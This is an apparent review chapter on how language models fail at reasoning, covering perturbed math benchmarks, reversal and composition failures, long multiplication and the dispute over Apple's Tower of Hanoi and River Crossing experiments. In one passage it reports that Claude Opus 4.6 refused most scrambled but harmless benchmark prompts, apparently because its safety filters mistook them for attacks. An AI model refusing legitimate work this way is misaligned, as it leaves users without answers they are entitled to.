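| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions barely affected the strongest models' scores, and o1-mini improved slightly. Weaker models lost more, and 21 of the 25 models tested did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Harder arithmetic is probably not the reason, because the two models the researchers checked could add numbers of up to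 four digits almost perfectly.

Scores also varied from one set of 100 questions to the next. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that changing only the names could cause variation, and wrote that nobody would expect this of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics. But scores on 100 questions vary by chance. If a pupil solves each problem with probability p, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the pupil's score on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.79, the model's average, and n = 100, that is about 4 points. The model's scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, which is no more than occasional mistakes would produce.

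The evidence for a drop in scores from the original questions to the new versions has a similar weakness. Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact, although it came from a small sample. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected that the test should allow for chance in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their result is not statistically significant under such a test.

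The extra conditions had a much larger effect. In one template, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. A harder version adds a lower rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills above $10, which brings the total down to $18. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than half on these harder problems, while o1-preview did about as well as before. The harder versions require more steps, so they test ability as well as robustness. o1-preview's result suggests that reinforcement learning for reasoning may already have removed a weakness that was severe in other models of the same year.

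Pennino and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Code*, used the same harder set to test a programming model with seven billion parameters. Standard reinforcement learning reduced the model's accuracy from 58.8% to 20.1% when the prompt contained one solved example. When they changed the reward to account for answer length and removed a penalty for departing from the original model, training raised accuracy without an example from 29.8% to 67.3%. The details of reinforcement learning can therefore matter as much as whether developers use it.

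### One irrelevant statement

Adding a statement that looks relevant but isn't did the most damage. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185. Every model did much worse on these problems. Scores fell by about 15 points for o1-preview and 32 for GPT-4o, far more than chance would explain.

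Solved examples did not reliably help. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models a prompt with eight solved versions of the same question, each without the irrelevant statement, so the models only had to repeat the method with new numbers. Several models scored about the same as before, although some weaker ones improved a lot. According to the researchers, models tend to turn statements into operations without understanding them, such as treating a "discount" as a multiplication whatever the context.

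Some of the problems are less clear than the one about kiwis. In one, someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A careful reader might do the same, because people who add a condition to a question usually mean it to affect the answer. Part of the drop may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about what the questioner meant. That does not explain the errors on the kiwi problem, because small kiwis still count toward the total.

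Nobody seems to have published results on this set of problems for a leading model from 2025 or 2026, and the closest later studies use other problems. *DAGGER* (2026) tested small models on Bengali word problems with distracting information. Ordinary models lost up to 40.7 points, while reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points and wrote about five times as many tokens. Quantities that belonged to a related person or object lowered scores the most, as if the library problem also gave the number of books on the next shelf. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 often used an irrelevant number in their solutions and reached a wrong answer.

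Model size helps to some extent. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), larger versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model family, were better than smaller ones at ignoring distracting numbers in complex problems, but not consistently in simple ones. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) put mathematical problems in a concrete context. Larger models again did better, but accuracy fell sharply for all models, whatever their design or training.

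Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested much newer models, but with meaningless text instead of plausible statements. They put about 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of questions from four public benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. But an average can hide changes on individual questions that cancel out. If a model's chance of answering one question correctly falls from 100% to 60%, and its chance on another rises from 40% to 80%, the average stays at 70%.

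Zhang and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change on each question, ignoring its direction, and corrected for random variation. The average change for GPT-5.5 was at most 4.9 points, but its accuracy fell by an average of up to 12.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. GPT-5.4 was less stable on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Its overall accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, but it lost 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning mode or set it to its lowest level, and more reasoning partly reduced the instability. So the newest models are far less sensitive to irrelevant text on average, but a user who needs one particular answer can rely on them less than the average suggests.

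### Sentences in another order

The order of the premises in a logical argument doesn't affect what follows from them. "If the alarm rings, the guard wakes. If the guard wakes, he locks the gate. The alarm rings" implies that the guard locks the gate, whatever order the sentences are in. But Song and colleagues cite experiments by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which rearranging premises affected models' answers.

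A likely reason is that the model processes text from left to right, so each token can use only earlier ones. If "The alarm rings" comes first, the network can apply each rule as it processes it. If that sentence comes last, the network has already processed the rules without the fact that makes them relevant. It can still use the rules when it processes the final token, but it has to link them there, in the layers that remain. A chain of thought should reduce this difficulty, because the model can write out the premises again in a convenient order.

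*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) included reversed sentences in a much harsher test. It altered problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination in thirteen ways. Some changes were mild, such as writing "not not least" for "least". Others mixed two problems letter by letter or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. Where a change had to be undone, the prompt explained how, and the model had to recover the problem before solving it. On average, accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B, two smaller models with downloadable parameters.

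Not all of these losses are reasoning failures. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, mainly because it refused most of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters took the text for an attempted attack. They also counted an answer as wrong if it reached a limit of 32,000 tokens, which penalises a model that decodes the text correctly but slowly. GPT-5.4's good results are easier to interpret, because a model that can unscramble thirteen kinds of text and still solve nearly all the problems does not depend on their familiar wording.

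### Combining two facts

A model may correctly identify Marie Curie's country of birth as Poland and Poland's capital as Warsaw, but fail to name the capital of the country where she was born. Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap to measure such failures. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that the term refers to two-hop questions that a model gets wrong despite answering both of the simpler questions correctly. If a model answers both simpler questions correctly in 80 out of 100 cases, and the two-hop question correctly in 60 of those 80, the gap is 20/80, or 25%. The measure excludes cases where the model lacks one of the facts, so that missing facts aren't counted as failures to combine them.

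A correct answer is harder to interpret than a wrong one. Curie was born in Warsaw, so a model that only associates her name with the city would answer correctly without using the link to Poland. A good set of questions has to exclude such shortcuts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* summarises studies of the networks' internal workings, in which models often retrieved the linking fact (here, Poland) but did not use it in their later layers. The models may retrieve it too late in their fixed stack of layers for the remaining layers to use it.

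*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes an even simpler test, in which the prompt contains all the facts. It gives the birth years of three people, states that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the birth year of one of these others. For example, the prompt might state that Ben was born in 1961 and that Clara was born in the same year as Ben, then ask when Clara was born. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. The researchers pre-trained networks of several designs, with up to eight billion parameters, on up to one trillion tokens of text. Only the largest transformers beat guessing, with about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Other wordings and kinds of fact gave similar results.

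These results don't support a strong conclusion, because the networks had only general pre-training and Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as the largest of them. Models with more training and room to write out their steps can handle much longer chains. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) tested models on questions with two possible answers, in levels of increasing depth. GPT-5 averaged 99.88% over depths 0 to 11 without any solved examples, while GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, was right only 70.5% of the time at depth 2 even with five examples. The two models differ in more than reasoning training, so the comparison does not identify the cause of the gap, but it does show that difficulty with two or three steps is no longer a general property of language models.

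Song and colleagues describe a similar gap for pairs of mathematical problems, which models solve separately but fail when they have to use the answer to one in the other. A model that solves each problem 90% of the time should solve both only 81% of the time, even if combining them adds no difficulty, so only a result below 81% would suggest that the model has trouble combining them.

### Long multiplication

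Multiplication combines steps rather than facts. For example, 47 × 36 can be worked out by adding 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410 to get 1,692. Each of these results depends on products of single digits and on carried digits. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues represented such tasks as graphs, with a node for each intermediate result and arrows to the results that depend on it. They then looked for parts of these graphs in the training data. According to a summary by Mirzadeh and colleagues, complete parts of the calculation appeared much more often in the training data when the model's answer was right than when it was wrong. This suggests that the models were recalling and joining pieces of calculations from their training data.

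Accuracy also falls quickly as the numbers become longer, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Multiplying two k-digit numbers takes k² single-digit products, or 9 for three-digit numbers, 25 for five-digit numbers and 100 for ten-digit numbers. If a system uses the right method but has an independent 1% chance of getting each product wrong, and never corrects its mistakes, it will get every product right in 91%, 78% and 37% of cases respectively. Mistakes in addition and carrying would lower these figures further. Accuracy would therefore fall steeply for a careless user of the correct method as well as for a system that has no method.

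Song and colleagues report that when multiplying, language models have particular trouble with the middle digits of the product and are better at finding the first digit than the last. For a pupil using long multiplication, the last digit is the easiest. The product of 47 and 36, for example, must end in 2 because 7 × 6 = 42. The beginning is easy to estimate, since the answer is somewhat less than 50 × 36 = 1,800. The models' errors therefore look more like those of someone who estimates the size of the answer and fills in the rest than those of someone who makes occasional slips in long multiplication.

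Models also have to write the first digit first, whereas the school method produces the last digit first. One proposed remedy is to train them to write the digits in reverse order. In practice, developers mostly let a model use a calculator or run a program, and Song and colleagues complain that this has drawn attention away from arithmetic within the network. Models still make arithmetic errors. When Zhang and colleagues added meaningless text to MMLU-Pro questions, about 62% of the new errors that GPT-5.4 made with its reasoning mode off were mistakes in calculation.

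### Facts learned in one direction

A model trained on the sentence "Ada Lindqvist is the mayor of Norrby" (both names are invented) may learn to complete "Ada Lindqvist is" but be unable to answer "Who is the mayor of Norrby?" Berglund and colleagues first reported this in 2023 and called it the reversal curse. It concerns facts the model must recall from its parameters. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model can find the name there.

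Next-token prediction offers a simple explanation. Training on this sentence makes "mayor of Norrby" more probable after "Ada Lindqvist is". It does not directly make "Ada Lindqvist" more probable after "The mayor of Norrby is", because the words never appeared in that order. Song and colleagues note that the curse does not affect BERT, an older transformer that learns by filling in missing words from the text on both sides, so the cause is training in one direction rather than the transformer itself.

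Larger models learn from more text, which might contain each fact in both orders. But Golovneva and colleagues (2024), cited by Song and colleagues, used Zipf's law to argue that scaling alone cannot solve the problem. Under this law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. If facts follow the same pattern and the most common fact appears a million times, the fact at rank r appears about 1,000,000/r times. If one mention in twenty has the reverse order, a fact ranked below about 50,000 will appear in reverse less than once on average.

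With ten times as much text, that threshold moves to rank 500,000, but the larger collection also contains many more rare facts, so there will always be a long tail of facts that appear in only one order. This is a convincing argument against the claim that pre-training on natural text is enough, but it does not apply if developers change the text. Several groups have added reversed sentences to the training data, and some keep names and other units intact within them, so that the model still learns "Ada Lindqvist" and not "Lindqvist Ada". A model that can search the web can also look up the mayor, and one that writes a chain of thought may be able to list people connected with the town and check each one in the direction it learned.

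Newer commercial models are hard to test for this weakness because a fair test needs facts that appear in only one order in the training data, which outsiders cannot inspect. Researchers can instead fine-tune a model on invented facts, but what it learns from a little extra training may differ from what it learns in pre-training.

### Pattern matching, tokens and carelessness

Mirzadeh and colleagues think that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The calculations in *Faith and Fate* fit this view, and so do the subtracted kiwis, since word problems about fruit often involve taking some away. But the view doesn't specify how abstract an imitated pattern can be. The rule "to find a third of any number, divide it by three" is also a pattern, and a model that learns it can use it on numbers that never appeared in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues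 accept that models can match abstract reasoning steps and go beyond memorising words. If a model's patterns still work when problems have new names, new numbers and extra conditions, as o1-preview's largely did, it is hard to say what genuine reasoning would add.

For some failures, the division of text into tokens is a simpler explanation, because a model usually does not see the letters of a common word separately. When Golikov and colleagues mixed two problems letter by letter, the familiar tokens disappeared, and some of the downloadable models solved none of the problems. The direction of the text also affected scores. On one set of problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth in rows and 65% when it ran up and down in columns, while Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1%. Tokenization probably also contributes to errors in counting letters, which Song and colleagues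 say persist even in reasoning models, but it cannot explain why a model subtracts the small kiwis.

Carelessness explains other results. A person who understands long division can still forget a digit sometimes. The instability that Zhang and colleagues measured is partly similar, and looks more like unstable performance near the limit of a model's ability than a missing skill. Meaningless text had a larger effect on questions about which the model was already uncertain, although the correlation was modest (0.21) after they corrected for chance. The text improved some answers and spoiled others, and the affected questions were different for each model.

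Repeated attempts can help separate slips from misunderstandings. If a model has an independent 20% chance of a slip on every question, taking the majority of five answers raises its accuracy from 80% to about 94%. If it instead misunderstands the same fifth of the questions every time, the majority answer to those is also wrong and accuracy stays at 80%. The errors with irrelevant statements are probably mostly misunderstandings, since quite different models made the same subtraction. In that case, more test-time compute would help only if the model used it to reread the question, not just to repeat the calculation.

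### Comparisons with people

To call a failure inhuman, researchers need to know how people do on the same questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues compare the models with an imagined schoolchild rather than real ones. Golikov and colleagues describe their changes as trivial for a person with pen, paper and the decoding rules, but this is a design principle rather than a measured result. The claim is easier to believe for "not not least" than for a page of text in which two competition problems alternate letter by letter. Without a human control group, a 15-point drop on the irrelevant statements is hard to interpret, because tired or hurried people also use numbers they don't need.

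Other experiments do compare models with people, and the results are mixed. Song and colleagues cite evidence that earlier information interferes with recall of later updates much more in models than in people. They also cite many biases that models share with people, including sensitivity to framing and better reasoning about familiar topics than about abstract ones. Models may have learned some of these biases from human writing, and human raters may have strengthened them during post-training. An error that people also make is a poor reason to deny that a system has human-level intelligence, but it may be a very good reason not to use the system for tasks such as checking invoices.

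Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5, a small model, on 10,000 problems with one extra condition. It improved slightly on such problems but did worse on those with two extra conditions. They took this as a sign that more training data will not improve reasoning in language models. An experiment on one small model cannot support such a general claim, and their table shows o1-preview solving 94% of the problems with two extra conditions.

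When a model passes a test that earlier models failed, the result does not show what caused the improvement. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 300 papers and concluded that gains may come from prompting, retrieval or the structure of a particular benchmark instead of better general reasoning. A failed test shows that a given model, with a given prompt and amount of computation, gets certain questions wrong, but not that the weakness is permanent. *Physics of Language Models* gives stronger evidence of a lasting weakness on two-hop questions because it compares several model designs and sizes under controlled conditions. But the largest transformers had begun to do better than chance, and the experiment covered only pre-training.

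## Experiments that make problems longer

A model that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long problems, because one mistake is often enough to make the result wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, all T steps succeed with probability pᵀ.

The Tower of Hanoi shows how quickly this number shrinks. A stack of disks stands on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom and the smallest at the top. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten. A solver that gets each move right with probability 0.999 finishes ten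 disks without a mistake in about 36% of attempts, and raising that probability to 0.9999 increases the success rate to about 90%.

| Chance of getting each move right | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 13 disks (8,191 moves) | Moves at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 0.03% | 693 |
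| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 44% | 6,931 |

The last column comes from setting pᴴ = ½ and taking logarithms, which gives H = ln ½ / ln p. When p is close to 1, this is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can handle problems ten times as long. (METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the same halfway point but measures tasks by how long they take a person.)

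The formula supports both pessimists and optimists. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide entitled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token after another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to make the optimistic case. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it raises the halfway point from 69 steps to 693. Progress can therefore seem to slow on short tests while the length of problem a model can finish grows rapidly.

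Both arguments assume that the solver never corrects a mistake. If a solver with a 0.1% error rate corrects nine out of ten mistakes before going on, its effective error rate is 0.01%, and its success rate on ten disks rises from 36% to 90%. The steps are then no longer independent, because a later step can undo an earlier mistake. Dependence can also lower the success rate, if one mistake makes the next more likely. The formula is therefore best used as a baseline to compare with models' actual performance.

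### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers published the best-known experiment of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. Four of the six authors had also worked on *GSM-Symbolic*, the study with the small kiwis.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one gap between the colours, and the player must swap the two sides by sliding checkers forward or jumping them over one of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 for four checkers of each colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving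 only the top block of a stack.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, the model R1 is based on. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move. An attempt failed if it contained an illegal move, but the solution did not have to be the shortest.

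On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the largest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer chains of thought, until the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed. Beyond that point, the chains became shorter, although most were far below the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of a fundamental limit on what reasoning models can gain from test-time compute.

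"The Illusion of Thinking" examined the solutions that Claude tried in its chain of thought. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right answer early and then went on to try wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually found the right answer late, after many wrong attempts. On hard puzzles, it found no correct solution and often stuck with an early wrong one until it stopped.

How many moves a model made before failing depended on the puzzle and its size. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and could go wrong as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models therefore saw few of them in training. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer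 than 50 with twelve.

The most striking result came when the researchers added an algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping to the prompt, so that in their view the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy hardly changed and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as discovering them.

This conclusion is much better supported for the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm determines every move. Critics suggested that supplying the algorithm made no difference because the models already knew it, and Shojaee and colleagues replied that Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, gave the same result. But the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping is only a general search procedure that tries each possible move and goes back after a dead end, so the model still has to find the solution. The Checker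 Jumping result therefore does not show that models fail to carry out a plan they have.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

Within days, Alex Lawsen posted a short preprint in reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. Several of its objections became standard in the dispute. Lawsen supplied the main idea, ran the tests and noticed the error in River Crossing, while Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing. He thought Claude deserved to be first author, but the preprint server's rules did not allow it. He also had to correct a calculation in an earlier version.

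His objection about output limits is based on the length of the answer. At about ten tokens per move, the full solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit of 64,000, but 13 disks take about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed sizes above 12 disks from their results. But the collapse came at much smaller sizes. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is 4% of the limit.

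Lawsen concedes in the revised version that the models failed well before they reached their output limit. He argues instead that they deliberately stop early, and cites an output that reads, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may explain some short answers, but Shojaee and colleagues point out that most failures were wrong moves. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 or 50 moves, while the model was still writing out the solution.

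They also tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the failures. Models normally pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. With the temperature at zero, R1 always picked the most probable token and collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

The objection to River Crossing was correct. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple's experiment included such cases and counted them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues now use only smaller cases, and reply that the models had already failed with three pairs, a case that can be solved in 11 moves.

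*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated parts of the experiment with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, with ten attempts at each. Gemini had little difficulty with a two-person boat, the boat size in Apple's 11-move case, and solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. The failure at 11 moves was therefore a weakness of the models Apple tested, not of reasoning models in general.

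The Tower of Hanoi remained difficult even when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, yet the model still failed consistently at about eight disks, which rules out the output limit as the main cause. Accumulated mistakes could still explain the failure, because the model had to make all 255 moves correctly, and dividing them among several requests does not change the probability of doing so, pᵀ.

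The models also used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle became too hard. Each request called for only a few moves, so a tendency to avoid long answers does not explain the drop well. The Spanish team suggests that the models somehow detect that a problem is beyond them. Neither study tested this directly, for example by training a model to continue and measuring whether its accuracy improved.

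### Comparing the collapse with the baseline

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three researchers at the drug company Pfizer, object in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that Apple's paper gives no confidence intervals and never compares its results with pᵀ, the chance of getting all T moves right if each move independently has probability p of being right. A model that gets 99.99% of moves right would complete the 13-disk puzzle, which takes at least 8,191 moves, only 44% of the time, so a collapse might be just what probability theory predicts.

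The lack of confidence intervals matters little for the main result. If a model fails all 25 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 11%, but that is far below the near-perfect scores on small puzzles.

The comparison with pᵀ goes against Khan and colleagues, because a constant small risk of error at each move cannot account for the collapse. If "almost every time" means that Claude solved five disks in 95% of attempts, then with a constant error rate it should solve eight disks in 0.95^(255/31), or about 66%, of attempts. Its actual accuracy was close to zero, so mistakes per move became more frequent as the puzzle grew.

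### Adding tools

Critics also objected that Apple did not let the models run programs. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, and each answer took fewer than 5,000 tokens, although a full list would have had 32,767 moves. He calls the test preliminary because he could afford only a few trials. The models could state the method, but the standard program is so common that they may have reproduced it from memory.

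Khan and colleagues tested models on River Crossing with and without tools. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and a three-person boat, and sometimes labelled solvable puzzles "logically impossible". When it could run Python programs, it solved the five-pair puzzle, as did GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Both usually wrote a breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of one crossing, then every sequence of two, and so on until it finds a solution.

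With 20 pairs and a four-person boat, such a search would take too long. GPT-4o instead used a rule that looked plausible but was wrong, ran it and presented an invalid solution. o4-mini's first rule was also wrong, but its program simulated the crossings and exposed the fault, and the model replaced the rule with one that worked. This is a case study of two models, so it cannot establish how often either outcome occurs. Still, it shows that a tool does not help much if the model gives it the wrong plan and does not check the result.

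Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study reasoning rather than obtain solutions. They compare the tools to software in an examination on integration, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the method. This defence is fair, but it limits what the experiment can show. The results count against the claim that scaling language models alone is enough for AGI. They have little bearing on the claim that language models will be one component of AGI, since a program that moves disks flawlessly is among the easiest components to add.

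### Carrying out a plan that is given

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task that required no planning. Their prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, the researchers name a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12, "river" is −30 and "stone" is 7, the correct totals are 12, −18 and −11.

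The first experiment tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models went considerably longer without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge. Taking a majority vote over several answers from a smaller model did not produce the same gain.

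Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation continued. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so earlier errors in the running total did not explain the decline. The models may have done worse because the text grew longer or because they imitated their own earlier mistakes.

To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with totals that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models without reasoning, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more errors, and using a larger model did not fix this. They call this effect self-conditioning. It fits the way pre-training works, since the most likely continuation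 of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason did not have this weakness, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model to produce correct results rather than likely text. These models also do not see their chains of thought from previous turns, which may protect them from old mistakes. Removing earlier turns from the prompt helped ordinary models too, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

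The experiment leaves open whether earlier mistakes within a single chain of thought can mislead reasoning models. Claude tended to stick to an early wrong solution in Apple's hardest puzzles, which suggests that they can. In that setting, the faulty text stays in the model's context while it continues to reason.

The researchers then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than about six words, which agrees with the theoretical results on answering in a single pass. With reasoning, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent and it never corrected any, an 80% success rate over 2,176 steps would mean about one mistake in every 10,000 steps.

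However, adding numbers is unusually easy for a long problem, because the order does not matter. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, a player cannot make the hundredth move without knowing the position after the ninety-ninth. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their single-turn task can in principle be solved in parallel, and that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world. But they also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which an agent shops on a simulated website.

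### Planning tests and newer models

Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order. PlanBench, a set of planning tests, includes Blocks World, which researchers have often used with only three to five blocks. In 2022, Valmeekam and colleagues summed up their results in the title *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. Two years later, they tested OpenAI's o1 on PlanBench, and Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that o1 was a significant improvement on earlier models.

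Small changes in a planning test can make a large difference. Lawsen noticed that Apple asked models to solve Blocks World in the minimum number of moves, although its simulator accepted any valid solution. A suitable program can easily find a reasonably short solution, but finding the shortest is intractable in the worst case, so a model that followed the instruction had a much harder problem than the one Apple scored. Apple removed this requirement from the prompt in the revised paper. Randomness in the model's output also mattered. R1 solved 44.1% of four-block puzzles at the usual temperature and almost none at a temperature of zero.

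In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues extended Apple's method to nine puzzles and newer models in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They kept the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing, and added Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, graph colouring, measuring water with two jugs, sums in which letters stand for digits, and Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a set of logical conditions true). Each puzzle had five or six levels of difficulty. Six models attempted the puzzles without tools, and a program checked their answers.

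GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all the problems and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested, did much worse. Only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained reliable at River Crossing, and GPT-5 Pro solved the satisfiability problems at every level up to the sixth. But no model solved the hardest water-jug problems, and only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved any Sudoku puzzles, both at the easiest level. In the Tower of Hanoi, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed at the fourth level.

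Success varied across puzzles. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube problems, yet it often failed early on puzzles with many interacting conditions. Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models depend on brittle methods that work for one kind of problem but not for others. The answer format may also partly explain the poor Sudoku results, because the model had to return the grid as a string of 81 characters, and one misplaced digit was enough to fail.

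Utsho and colleagues also treat the sudden drop in accuracy as evidence against genuine reasoning, because they expect a genuine reasoner's accuracy to decline gradually. But in the Tower of Hanoi, as in long multiplication, accuracy also falls steeply for a solver who knows the method but makes occasional mistakes. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a solver who gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time.

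They also say that larger models and longer reasoning are not enough for robust performance. Their data cannot show whether this is true, because the six models come from different companies and differ in more than size. The two most successful, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, are newer than any model Apple tested, but so is Kimi K2 Thinking, which was among the weakest. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the levels at which GPT-5 Pro failed do not show the limit of current models.

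### Finding a plan and carrying it out

River Crossing separates finding a plan from carrying it out well, because a long solution can be easier to find than a short one. With a four-person boat, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeating this until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the rule is never broken. This simple method takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. With a three-person boat, two pairs cannot travel together, and there are very few valid solutions for five pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, where the difficulty is finding a plan. GPT-4o's failure with 20 pairs was also a planning failure, since Python carried out its faulty rule exactly as written.

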